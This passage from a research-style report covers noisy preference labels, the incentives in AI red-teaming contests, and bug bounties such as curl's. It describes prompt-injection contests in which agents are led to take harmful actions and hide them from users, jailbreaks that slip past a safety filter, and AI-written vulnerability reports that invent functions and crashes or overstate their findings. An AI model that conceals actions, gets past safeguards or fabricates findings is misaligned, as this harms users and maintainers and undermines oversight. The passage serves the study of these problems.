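The simplest remedy is to delete bad labels, but this requires identifying them first. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a program on five preference datasets to flag labels that were likely to be wrong. It flagged 4% of the labels in one human-labelled dataset, 39% in Anthropic's and 48% in a third.

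These figures are not error rates, since a dataset with 48% of its labels wrong would contain almost no information about what people prefer. Many of the flagged labels are probably close calls or differences in taste. Wu notes that Anthropic's researchers agreed with its annotators only 63% of the time, and cites *Diverging Preferences* (2025), which found that people's disagreements were systematic rather than random in over 30% of examples.

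A filter can easily remove such disagreement as if it were error. Pan and colleagues' method lets the developer choose what share of the data to keep, then leaves out labels that contradict the consensus on similar answers. This should remove many careless clicks. But if 20% of annotators prefer an answer that reflects their religious beliefs, their labels also contradict the consensus. Deleting those labels would train the reward model as if nobody preferred that answer.

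*RLTHF* (2025) reversed the labels that a model disagreed with, which were 25% of the labels in Anthropic's dataset and 20% of those in a set of summaries. Language models trained on the altered labels improved more than those trained on the originals. That suggests the reversals corrected more mistakes than they introduced, but an average improvement can't show how many overruled annotators had good reasons for their choices.

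Filtering by feature can also discard a lot of data. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues tried to remove format bias by deleting every comparison that contained lists or bold text. The reward model stopped favouring either format, but the filter removed 57% of the data. The model's accuracy fell from 71.4% to 64.4% on difficult chat questions and from 83.1% to 75.5% on safety questions.

Giving some annotators less weight keeps more of the data, but the result depends on how the organiser sets the weights. Test questions can justify a low weight for someone who guesses. Agreement with other annotators is a worse guide. In the earlier arithmetic example, seven annotators in ten miss an error and choose the wrong answer. Each of them agrees with six of the other nine, while each careful annotator agrees with only two. Weighting by agreement would raise the wrong answer's share from 70% to 88%.

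Written reasons may not help much in choosing the weights. Wu asked 50 people to compare chatbot answers and explain some of their choices. On four of the 20 comparisons, Wu then showed them the answer they had rejected and presented it as their choice. They failed to object 91% of the time, and many gave reasons for preferring it. A sensible explanation is therefore weak evidence that someone preferred the answer they are defending.

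### Training methods that allow for errors

Instead of deleting labels, a developer can change the training formula to allow for some of them being wrong. If the errors are random and the developer knows their rate, the formula at the start of this section also works in reverse:

p = (observed share − g / 2) / (1 − g)

If 34% of the labels are coin flips, correcting for them recovers the true share of 55% from an observed 53.3%. But if the careless annotators favour longer answers, the same correction increases the error. From the longer answer's observed share of 57%, it gives an estimate that 60% of attentive annotators prefer that answer, when only 45% do.

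Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, compared several versions of DPO on data with unevenly spread errors, which they created by reversing labels on pairs selected by features such as the answers' length. cDPO and rDPO assume that every label is equally likely to be wrong. The researchers' own version, FA-DPO, estimates a separate error rate for each comparison. The table shows accuracy on clean test data for a small language model.

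| Labels reversed | Ordinary DPO | cDPO | rDPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 67% | 70% | 73% |
| 20% | 59% | 59% | 62% | 70% |
| 40% | 52% | 54% | 48% | 71% |

FA-DPO had an advantage because it used length as a feature, and the researchers had used length to help decide which labels to reverse. A developer with real annotators has to guess which features are associated with mistakes. The experiment doesn't test a bias towards long answers, because the researchers reversed labels without regard to which answer was longer.

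Lower accuracy didn't always come with much worse writing. With 40% of the labels reversed, answers from the model trained with ordinary DPO beat the starting model's answers 64% of the time, compared with 67% when no labels were reversed. But on a second dataset, reversing just 10% of the labels cut the win rate from 87% to 34%.

For a known bias, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues had more success with a reward model that gives separate scores for quality and format. The sum of the two scores has to predict the annotators' choices, but training penalises any link between the quality score and the number of lists or bold words. This removed nearly all of the format bias with little or no loss of accuracy. The method works because a program can count lists, but flattery is harder to measure. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting points when a model agrees with a user's false belief, but they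 warn that the model may learn to exploit the mistakes of whatever program detects the agreement.

Algorithms designed to withstand label errors can't replace good labels. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested such algorithms on problems with checkable answers. With half the labels wrong, they all did 3.1 to 7.3 points worse than ordinary training on clean data.

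### Letting AI models check the labels

Checking millions of labels by hand would cost too much, so some developers have people check a small part and AI models check the rest. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) started with 40 million comparisons, mostly from public datasets. Human annotators verified a small set under strict rules. They could use search engines and chatbots, but had to make the final decision themselves.

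The researchers trained a reward model, found the human-verified comparisons that it got wrong, and looked for similar ones in the unverified data. Several language models then labelled these, guided by human-labelled examples. Eight rounds produced about a million comparisons, and the researchers processed the rest automatically to reach 26 million. A reward model trained on them with the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula beat all existing open reward models on seven tests. Among one family of older models, those with modified training formulas had done no better on average than the original, which also suggests that improving the data helps more than changing the formula.

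The automatic stage keeps a comparison without further checks if the current reward model is confident that the comparison's label is right. Labels that reflect a bias the reward model already has could therefore go unchecked, while labels that might have corrected the bias go to other AI models for review. Those models have their own biases. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested pairs of answers that differed mainly in flattery, and found that people chose the flattering answer about half the time, while AI judges chose it 75–85% of the time.

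Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried adding comparisons in which the answer with the unwanted feature loses. This reduced reward models' disagreement with human majorities from 39.4% to 32.5% and left the models' general accuracy about the same. Like the two-score model, this method can only correct a bias that somebody has already noticed.

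## What red-teaming contests bring in and leave out

Red-teaming contests reward outsiders for finding faults in AI models, and the entries are an unusual kind of label. In each one, the entrant reports that a specific input made a specific model do something it shouldn't, and a judge decides whether it did.

### From a target to a test set

Gray Swan, a security company that tests models for AI developers, runs some of the largest red-teaming contests, hosted on a site called Arena (not the voting site of the same name). *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week contest there with $40,000 in prizes.

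The organisers wrote 41 scenarios in which an AI agent, a model that can take actions such as sending emails, works on an ordinary task. Each scenario specified a harmful action, such as marking an important email as read. Contestants had to plant text in something the agent would read, so that it took the harmful action and its reply gave the user no sign that anything was wrong.

Contestants could make several attempts and look at the agent's replies before submitting an attempt for judging. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the action, and a language model scored the reply from 0 to 10 on criteria such as concealment. An attempt had to score above 7 on every criterion to succeed.

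Afterwards the organisers sampled up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, a total of 2,679 attacks that could be used to test other models. To help make models more robust, they gave each developer the attacks on its own models and gave the full data to government AI institutes in Britain and the United States.

The choice of targets limits what a contest can find. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and concluded that the range of risks covered is "a design decision rather than a discovery." They then gave an AI attacker 45 versions of real instructions and ran 22,500 attacks. The attacker succeeded more often when the instructions named either a broad kind of harm or one very specific harm than when they named something in between. It also succeeded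 more often when the instructions included examples, and less often when they defined the harm. People may respond differently from an AI attacker, but an organiser who rewrites the instructions could get different results from the same model.

### What each scoring rule pays for

| Rule | What it pays for | What it tends to leave unsearched |
|---|---|---|
| Points per success | Many successes, including near-copies | Models and scenarios that take a long time to break |
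| Prize for the first success | Speed, and targets nobody has broken | A second weakness in a target that somebody has broken |
| Fewest attempts | Planning, or practice that doesn't count | Ideas that need a lot of trial and error |
| Shortest attack | Trimming a known attack | Attacks that need a long text or conversation |
| Points for each different task | One success on every task | Other ways to fail the same task |
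| Extra points for novelty | Entries that look unlike earlier ones | Small variations that might still be dangerous |

Organisers often combine these rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a Gray Swan contest held in March and April 2025 that divided $171,800 among prizes for total successes, quantity, speed and first successes. The contest had several leaderboards to encourage people with different skills and strategies.

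HackAPrompt, a 2023 contest, rewarded short attacks. Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt*, give the formula for each of its ten challenges as

score = difficulty × (100,000 − length)

where difficulty runs from 1 to 10 and length is the number of tokens in the prompt. A success against ChatGPT counted double. (The paper's worked example uses 10,000 in place of 100,000.) With the larger number, cutting a prompt from 500 tokens to 50 raises the score by less than half a per cent. That is tiny, but it can decide the ranking between two teams that have solved the same challenges.

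Contestants solved nine of the ten challenges in the first few days, and nobody solved the tenth. Prompts got shorter towards the deadline, which Schulhoff and colleagues attribute to teams improving their scores. The scoring rule therefore rewarded a lot of work on attacks that already succeeded.

The rewards also seem to have influenced which models people attacked. The organisers expected GPT-3 to be the most popular target, partly because it was the default in the practice area, but it received only 10% of the practice prompts. ChatGPT received 49% and FlanT5-XXL 41%. Schulhoff and colleagues attribute this to the double score for ChatGPT and a separate $2,000 prize for the best entry against FlanT5-XXL, though some contestants also found FlanT5-XXL easier to fool.

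### When copying pays better than searching

In an invented example, a contest awards one point per success, and a contestant has ten hours left. She has a template that works on 30% of the model and scenario combinations she hasn't tried, and adapting it to each one takes five minutes. In ten hours she can make 120 tries and expect 36 points. If she instead spent the time looking for a new weakness, with a 20% chance of finding one, she would earn 0.2 points on average. Searching would earn as many points as reusing the template only if the contest added a 179-point bonus for a new weakness.

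Limiting the number of paid copies is cheaper. If the organiser pays for only five successes per template, the contestant will probably reach the limit in under an hour and a half. After that she loses nothing by searching for a new template, so even a small bonus gives her a reason to do it.

To enforce such a limit, the organiser has to recognise copies. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates that targeted the same model and scenario, but an entry with one changed word still counted as new. After the contest, they searched for near-copies that had worked in at least three scenarios, using a program that compares the meaning of texts. They found five groups, the largest of which contained 63 successes across 21 scenarios and nine models, all from one person.

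The five groups contained only 117 of the contest's 8,648 successes, so copying of this kind didn't dominate the data. However, the search ignored copies confined to one or two scenarios. Near-copies also have some value because they show developers how many models share a weakness.

Awarding points per success can also make contestants prefer easy targets to hard ones. Dziemian and colleagues hid the models' names and shuffled their order, but contestants could still learn which models were easier to attack. They made about 19,600 attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro, where 8.5% succeeded, and 12,000 on Claude Opus 4.5, where 0.5% did. The rare successes against Opus were more useful for testing. The 44 in the final collection worked on other models 44–81% of the time, while attacks that had succeeded against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus.

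*Adversarial Nibbler* (2024) describes a contest that rewarded variety. Contestants looked for harmless-looking prompts that made an image generator produce unsafe pictures. Five people checked each entry, and each one who rated the prompt safe and the picture unsafe added 0.2 points. The organisers then multiplied a contestant's total by a creativity score, which measured how much the prompts varied in meaning and kind of failure. This gives contestants less reason to keep submitting prompts on one subject. But they may be able to raise the creativity score by changing the subject of a prompt while using the same weakness.

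Prizes for early success may leave latecomers little to win. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) describes a challenge outside red-teaming that addressed this by resetting the baseline after the first week. It also set aside $6,000 to be split equally among everyone who improved the best result by at least 3%. Equal shares tempt people to enter under several names, and some other contests in the paper allow only one account per person.

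### What the contests collected

The hacker convention DEF CON hosted a public red-teaming exercise in Las Vegas in August 2023. According to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*, contestants had 50 minutes and a board of 21 tasks to choose from, and seven judges scored their entries. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, report that 2,244 people took part. The top three each won a graphics processor worth $4,500.

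| Contest | People | What they produced | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON 2023 | 2,244 | 17,469 conversations, 6,384 entries | 2,702 (42% of entries) |
| HackAPrompt 2023 | Over 2,800 | 560,161 practice prompts, 41,596 submitted prompts | 34,641 (83% of submitted prompts) |
| Gray Swan 2025 | Almost 2,000 | About 1.8 million attempts | Over 62,000 (3% of attempts) |
| Dziemian and colleagues | 464 | 271,588 attempts, 67,634 entries | 8,648 (13% of entries) |

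(The DEF CON slides give an acceptance rate of 45.39%, which doesn't match their own counts.)

These percentages are a poor guide to how safe the models were. Only 7.7% of prompts worked in HackAPrompt's practice area, where contestants could test them before submitting. Contestants also had to submit one file covering all the challenges, so a team that improved one prompt could resubmit the others unchanged. The 83% may therefore count some successes many times. Dziemian and colleagues' figures exclude exact duplicates.

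At DEF CON, people chose some tasks far more often than others. They had 2,350 conversations in which they tried to get a hidden credit card number, but only 191 about overcorrection, which meant showing that a model treated a majority and a minority group inconsistently. The credit card task has an obvious finish, while the overcorrection task requires comparing several answers, which is unattractive when people have only 50 minutes. A lack of entries on a subject is therefore weak evidence that a model handles it well.

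In ITPro Today's summary of the DEF CON results, chatbots were rather hard to trick into breaking their own rules but easy to push into inaccuracies. The eight models were not equally protected, though. According to the organisers' report, quoted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), some companies supplied research models with little safety training and others systems with extra safety layers. The organisers suggest using the conversations as a benchmark, but the data doesn't identify which company's model wrote each answer.

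A few people usually do most of the work, as in the leaderboard experiments. In Dziemian and colleagues' contest, the 50 busiest entrants accounted for about 88% of the activity. A contest with hundreds of entrants may therefore test a model against the habits of a few dozen of them.

Gray Swan began its largest contest yet in October 2026, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that new scenarios would appear each week until 2 November. A person must direct each AI agent under test, and anyone who ignores an agent that misbehaves on its own faces a ban from this contest and future ones.

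The company's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do this work. The best contestant on the original site was a lawyer from Melbourne with a talent for tricking chatbots, but attacks on agents take more technical skill. The community has stayed at about 15,000 people, which Fredrikson says has taken a lot of effort. The new site offers beginners' challenges and training certificates. These could attract a wider range of people, although the company has an interest in describing the field as open to newcomers.

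### Paying people without a contest

Red-teaming doesn't need prizes. For a 2022 study, Ganguli and others at Anthropic paid people to attack the company's models without competing against each other. Feffer and colleagues describe the study's instructions as very open. Participants were asked to "make the AI behave badly" and given some suggested topics but no worked examples, so they had to rely on their own judgement. Open instructions let people report harms that an organiser hadn't thought of, but they also make success harder to define than in HackAPrompt, where the model either produced the target text or didn't.

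Contests look cheap by comparison, with prize money of about $2.80 per success in Gray Swan's 2025 contest and $4.60 in Dziemian and colleagues'. These figures leave out the organisers' work, the cost of running the models, and the unpaid time of contestants who won little or nothing. People who can't afford to work for a chance of a prize may also stay away.

None of these contests randomly assigned people to be paid either by the hour or by contest rules, with the same models, targets and budget for both groups. An organiser could do this to test which method finds a wider range of failures.

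### When the judge is wrong

A contest rewards whatever its judge accepts, so contestants can profit from exploiting the judge's weaknesses. Gray Swan's 2025 contest used an AI judge for quick decisions, and contestants could appeal to experts from the British and American AI institutes. Appeals mainly correct cases where the judge wrongly rejected a successful attack, because contestants have no reason to appeal when a failed attack earns a point. The organisers later put the accepted attacks through a stricter AI judge before choosing 4,700 for a permanent test set.

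Even a fairly accurate judge can mark many failed entries as successes when most entries fail. If the judge in Dziemian and colleagues' contest wrongly accepted one failed entry in 50, about 1,200 of the 8,648 successes, or 14%, would be false. The researchers chose the pass mark of 7 from experience with earlier contests and did not test it on this contest's data.

An accepted attack may also have worked only by luck, since a model can respond differently to the same input. An attack that succeeds 5% of the time has a 64% chance of working at least once in 20 tries, and a contestant can submit a try that worked. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed, though at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models.

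HackAPrompt avoided most of this trouble. The organisers reran each submitted prompt with the model's randomness turned down as far as possible, and a program checked the output for the required text. The target was less realistic, though, because making a model print a harmless phrase doesn't show that it would do something dangerous.

DEF CON's 2024 contest required stronger evidence than a single bad answer. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge*, the winner's account, explains that contestants had to find flaws missing from the model card, a document that describes a model's abilities and limits. One claim on the card was that the model refused at least 95% of toxic questions about minority groups. A contestant would need about 220 questions to show that the true rate is 90%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of missing the difference.

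On the second day, the organisers added a higher prize tier for substantial flaws backed by hundreds of samples. The winner showed that the model gave legal advice and invented laws, and the organisers added a warning to the model card. Paying only for flaws that the developer has not already disclosed usefully rewards novelty, but it also makes judging harder. The judges had trouble with entries in languages such as Japanese and Korean, so the organisers restricted the contest to English.

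That restriction could hide the failures that English-speaking developers are likely to miss. By contrast, in a Singaporean challenge in late 2024, more than 350 people from nine countries tested four models for biased stereotypes in English and regional languages, according to Singapore AISI's *IMDA's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025).

Some organisers also check how contestants got their results. The organisers of a 2026 contest on attacking AI models for self-driving cars required technical reports from the leading teams and invalidated two teams' scores after reviewing the reports, according to the *Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge* (2026).

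### A prize for questions that models fail

In a related kind of contest, participants submit difficult questions instead of attacks. By 2024, leading models were scoring above 90% on popular tests, which made it hard to tell them apart. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI therefore offered experts prizes for questions that models couldn't answer. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents the resulting test, whose final version has 2,500 questions.

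A model can fail a question because it is hard, or because the answer key is wrong. If a correct model answer never matches a wrong key, the share of wrong keys among the questions that models fail is

wrong share = e / (e + (1 − e) × f)

where e is the share of wrong keys among all the questions people write, and f is the chance that models fail a question with a correct key. Suppose 5% of keys are wrong and models fail 20% of the other questions. Keeping only the failures raises the share of wrong keys from 5% to 21%. If the models improve and fail only 10% of the good questions, it rises to 34%. Nobody has to cheat for this to happen, because an honest mistake beats the models just as reliably as a brilliant question.

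The expert reviewers who were supposed to catch such mistakes spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to fully check its accuracy, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, noticed errors when it tested its agents on the exam. Its audit, which used human experts and AI analysis, found that published evidence directly contradicted the answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions, with a margin of error of 3.7 points. FutureHouse blamed the incentive used to build the test, and released a smaller set of questions it had checked.

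The organisers ran their own check and revised their paper in September 2025. They found that experts disagreed with 18% of the answers in a health-focused subset, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. The gap between the two audits therefore depends partly on how many experts have to object. If FutureHouse's figure is right, a model that answered every chemistry and biology question correctly would score only about 71% on them. But that figure doesn't apply to the rest of the exam, and an answer that contradicts the literature isn't always wrong.

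### Whether adversarial data trains better models

Developers may also train on the inputs that fooled a model, hoping to make the next one harder to fool. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) tested this in a large randomised experiment, reported in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. The experiment paid participants for fooling a model, though it wasn't a contest.

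Workers on Mechanical Turk read short Wikipedia passages and wrote five questions about each, marking the answers in the text. They earned 75 cents per passage. The researchers randomly assigned some workers to write ordinary questions and others to write questions that would fool a language model, either BERT or ELECTRA. Those who had to fool a model earned another 15 cents for each question it got wrong, which could double their pay. In all, 741 people wrote more than 150,000 questions.

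The researchers then built training sets of the same size, with the same number of questions per passage. One contained only questions that had fooled the model. Another contained a random sample of the same writers' questions, whether or not they had fooled the model, and a third contained ordinary questions. For the part of the experiment where writers tried to fool BERT, the table shows how often BERT gave exactly the right answer after training on each set.

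| Training questions | Earlier test designed to fool a model | SQuAD (Wikipedia) | HotpotQA (combining facts) | BioASQ (biomedicine) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9.1% | 56.4% | 41.2% | 35.1% |
| Random sample from writers trying to fool BERT | 12.4% | 51.9% | 37.5% | 30.3% |
| Only questions that fooled BERT | 11.0% | 42.6% | 27.2% | 23.5% |

Training on questions that people wrote to fool models generally helped on tests written the same way and usually hurt on others. In this comparison, training on ordinary questions gave significantly better results on nine of 12 other datasets. DROP was an exception elsewhere in the experiment, because adversarial training often helped on it, but its questions were also written to fool a model.

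Keeping only the successful questions made matters worse, and one likely reason is that the writers learned what BERT was good at and avoided it. In validation sets of 1,130 questions each, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 50 of those that had fooled BERT. Wrong answer keys may also have contributed. Other workers checked about 20% of the questions, and the researchers discarded a writer's work only if at least a fifth of the checked examples were wrong. Some errors could survive that check, and they would make up a larger share of the data once only the questions BERT was marked wrong on were kept.

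This is a reason for contest organisers to save unsuccessful attempts as well as winning entries. Schulhoff and colleagues did so, and published the practice prompts alongside the submitted ones. Still, the experiment used small models from before ChatGPT and questions with definite answers. A developer who wants to stop attacks also cares more about adversarial tests than someone building a general question-answering system does. For a chatbot, the equivalent problem might be that the model resists attacks but refuses too many harmless requests.

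Repeated rounds may work better than one. Kaushik and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Dinan and others in which models trained on adversarial data over several rounds became harder for people to fool. In a 2020 study by Nie and others, training on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial data also improved results on the original tests.

Newer models resist some contest attacks better. The attacks that Dziemian and colleagues collected worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro 45% of the time, but on the later Gemini 3 Pro only 16%. The two models differ in many ways, so these results don't show whether training on contest data caused the improvement. Training against attacks also doesn't guarantee safety. Meta's SecAlign-70B came from research on training models to resist this kind of attack, yet 217 of the 2,679 attacks in the collection came from successful attempts against it.

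Developers can now generate adversarial data without a contest. *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI used an in-house AI attacker to make GPT-5.6 more resistant to attacks, and considered the attacker too effective to release. But if an AI attacker's training rewards every success, it encourages the attacker to keep reusing whatever works, as prizes do for contestants.

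## How bug bounties shape the reports they pay for

Unlike a red-teaming contest, a bug bounty stays open, and people can earn money from it without beating a rival's score. Software companies ran bounties long before chatbots existed, so most of the evidence about how people respond to them comes from computer security.

### From a report to a payment

The organiser first publishes a scope, a list of the products and kinds of flaw that earn money. A researcher who finds a flaw submits a report, often through a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd. Reviewers then triage the report, deciding whether the claim is true, in scope and serious enough to matter. Reports that fail on any of these points earn nothing, according to *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025), a study of why organisers reject reports. The reviewers also check whether someone has already reported the flaw. If the report passes,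 they rate its severity, which largely determines the payment, and the organiser fixes the flaw.

The best public record of this process comes from curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes how Stenberg and six other experienced maintainers handled three or four reports a week. One of them usually replied within an hour. They quickly dismissed most reports and moved ordinary bugs to a public list. For the few real vulnerabilities, they agreed on a severity with the reporter and wrote a first fix, partly to check that they understood the problem.

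The curl bounty paid roughly $500 for a low-severity flaw, $2,500 for a medium one and almost $5,000 for a high one, according to *curl bug-bounty stats*, Stenberg's review of its first five and a half years. A reporter who persuaded the maintainers to raise a flaw's rating from low to medium therefore earned about five times as much. Reporters normally rated their findings several degrees worse than the maintainers did. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg calls it "basically unheard of" for a reporter to understate a problem.

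Of the 477 reports in that period, about 15% described real vulnerabilities, 19% described ordinary bugs and 65% described neither. Larger platforms also received many invalid reports. *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms* (Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags, 2016) cites invalid-report rates of 34.5% for Bugcrowd's public programmes between 2013 and mid-2015, and 54% for HackerOne before it tightened its rules. The platforms may not have counted ordinary bugs the way curl did, so these rates aren't directly comparable.

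Some platforms pay only the first person to report a flaw, and *Proposal of a Novel Bug Bounty Implementation Using Gamification* (2020) attributes reports that lack essential details to the race to be first. If three people find the same $1,000 flaw on the same day and have equal chances of being first, each can expect about $333. Any of them who spends another afternoon making the report clearer could lose the whole reward. AI tools make duplicate reports more likely because, as Stenberg (2026) notes in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, several people run the same tools on the same code.

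### When a doubtful report is worth sending

Suppose a valid report earns a reward R, preparing it costs c in time and money, and the organiser accepts it with probability p. On average, reporting pays when

p × R > c

If a bug report takes $100 worth of work and earns $1,000 when accepted, the reporter needs at least a 10% chance of acceptance to break even. If an AI tool cuts the cost to $1, a 0.1% chance is enough, so 999 of every 1,000 reports can be wrong without the reporter losing money.

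The organiser can raise the threshold by charging a penalty F for each rejected report. Reporting now pays when

p > (c + F) / (R + F)

| | Report costs $100 to prepare | Report costs $1 to prepare |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 10% | 0.1% |
| $50 penalty | 14.3% | 4.9% |

The penalty raises the threshold for submitting a low-effort report almost fiftyfold, and the threshold for a careful one by less than half. But a careful researcher with a 12% chance of being right, who would have reported before, now stays silent, so some real flaws go unreported.

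Without a penalty for invalid reports, people can profit from sending reports that are probably wrong, and the organiser has to check them. If a report costs $1 to produce and has a 0.5% chance of earning $1,000, it brings in $5 on average. Reviewers then receive 200 reports for every real flaw, and at half an hour each, they spend 100 hours finding it. In his slides, Stenberg quotes a real example from the company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large program cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Having an engineer spend half an hour on each would have cost $128,000, or about $36 per finding, compared with about 9 cents to produce it.

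Laszka and colleagues had already shown in 2016 why bounty hunters send unchecked reports. In their model, a hunter spends t hours searching and v hours checking the results. The search turns up D(t) possible flaws, of which a share Φ are real. The hunter's gain is

U = b × Φ × D(t) − W × (t + v)

where b is the average bounty and W is the value of an hour of the hunter's time. Checking appears in the formula only as a cost, so the best choice of v is zero. A hunter with 20 possible flaws, four of them real, earns four bounties by submitting all 20. Checking them first and submitting only the real ones earns the same four bounties for more work.

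A deduction for each false report changes this. If 80% of the hunter's unchecked findings are false and each false report costs $50, checking a finding saves $40 on average, so a check is worth making if it costs less than $40.

Laszka and colleagues compared deductions with two rules that platforms already used: accuracy requirements, which accept reports only from people with a good record, and limits on how many reports each person can send. In a simulation with two types of hunter, one better at checking than the other, the best deduction raised the organiser's net benefit by 52%, compared with 31% for the best accuracy requirement and 13% for the best limit. These figures depend on invented settings, and when bounties were low, none of the rules helped because they drove hunters away. HackerOne reported that invalid submissions fell to about 25% after it introduced accuracy requirements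 and limits, but that figure doesn't measure how many real flaws went unreported as a result.

Fines are also hard to collect from strangers. Stenberg decided against charging reporters a fee because international payments and disputes would add work, and a fee would shut out some people with real findings. HackerOne instead lowers a reporter's reputation score when an organiser rejects a report as baseless. Stenberg found this a mild deterrent, and it gave some reporters a reason to argue for a rejection category with no penalty. Reporters can also open a new account, so the most they lose is the time it takes to start again.

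### What happened when curl stopped paying

In 2025 the share of curl reports that described real vulnerabilities fell below 5%. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), Stenberg blames invented reports written by AI, people misled by AI, and reporters who argued at length for their findings but wouldn't help fix them. One AI-written report included a function that didn't exist, a crash that didn't happen and a made-up record of the computer's memory.

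According to the Linux news site LWN, Stenberg first added a form that asked reporters whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banned reporters could return under new names, and public shaming helped only a little. The bounty ended on 31 January 2026, after paying more than $100,000 and bringing in 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. In its new policy, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project blamed "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith".

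The threshold calculation explains why a low success rate didn't discourage people. Up to late 2024, curl had paid $84,260 for 477 reports, or $177 per report including the worthless ones. With the same average reward of about $1,220 and a success rate of 5%, a report would still have earned $61 on average, which is a poor return for two days of research but an excellent one for a minute with a chatbot.

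But money can't be the whole explanation. Reports to Ruby, Node and Rails, three other open-source projects that paid bounties, did not increase meaningfully over the same year. Reports to curl dropped when the payments stopped, but curl had also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, and it moved back on 1 March. By April, according to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of another of Stenberg's posts, the volume had doubled and the success rate had recovered, even though curl still wasn't paying for reports.

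| Reports to curl | Payment | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to late 2024 | Roughly $500 to $5,000 | 15% |
| 2025 | Bounty still running | Under 5% |
| Spring 2026 | None | 15–16% |
| Anthropic's scan, November 2026 | None | 11% |

AI tools improved during the months the third row covers, which probably explains much of the recovery, so the row doesn't prove that removing the money removed the bad reports. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, writes that invented reports had practically vanished since the spring, although all of the hundreds of recent reports involved AI to some extent. Reports also kept coming without the money, which suggests that R was never only cash. Public credit for finding a flaw in famous software is useful to a researcher or a company that sells an AI scanner.

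Accurate reports were harder to handle than nonsense, which the maintainers could often dismiss in minutes. By May 2026 they were receiving more than one a day, twice the rate of 2025, and Stenberg was spending almost all his time on them. The maintainers refused all vulnerability reports in July. *What the bliss taught us* (2026) describes this break as possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The backlog they had feared didn't arrive. According to Stenberg's weekly email of 8 August, curl received seven reports in the first week after reopening, one of them a real vulnerability. Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report minor flaws in public so that outsiders can help assess them.

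In November, an Anthropic service that scans open-source software sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that the maintainers, who had recently raised their standards, accepted five as vulnerabilities. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one was so wrong that following its advice would have created the vulnerability it described. Curl had volunteered for the scan and paid no bounty, so an AI tool can overstate its findings even when no reward is at stake.

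### When a model's answer counts as a flaw

The right input will usually reproduce a software flaw. But a language model may answer the same question correctly 19 times and wrongly once, and users expect some mistakes. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger et al., 2024) gives the example of lawyers who submitted court papers citing cases that a chatbot had invented. The invented cases might be part of the model's known error rate, or might point to a deeper problem that its developer should disclose.

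McGregor and colleagues ran the judging at DEF CON's 2024 contest, which worked like a short bug bounty on OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Over two days, 495 people produced 200 reports and earned $7,400. Reports had to contradict the model card, so the developer first had to state what the model was for.

The judges sent most reports back at the first stage, usually because they contained a single example of a known kind of failure. To keep people interested, the organisers began paying $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for evidence of a systematic flaw. Contestants could mass-produce jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and collect $50 for each. At the end of the first day, the judges stopped paying the $50 reward for jailbreaks.

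Both the original standard and the later change annoyed one security engineer, but he learned to test for general failures and won $2,350, including $1,000 for the best body of work. The judges believe he would have given up without the early $50 payments. His case is a good argument for small rewards with a limit on how many each person can collect.

Even with a clear standard of evidence, the judges had to decide what was harmful. The same answer can be dangerous for one user and useful to another, and an image that is taboo in one country may be celebrated elsewhere. Judging some reports also required knowledge of law or chemistry. The judges discovered that when OLMo's safety filter detected a harmful request, it prompted the model to refuse but did not block the answer. This made jailbreaks easier, so some reports had exposed a weakness in how the organisers had connected the filter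 to the model.

A similar disagreement arose in June 2026 over a reported jailbreak of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which the White House treated as a security problem. Willison (2026) quotes an argument that the prompts worked because they were ordinary requests for defensive security work, and that removing the model's ability to answer them would make it worse at fixing bugs. A bounty's reviewers would have had to settle that disagreement before deciding whether to pay.

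### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google pay for

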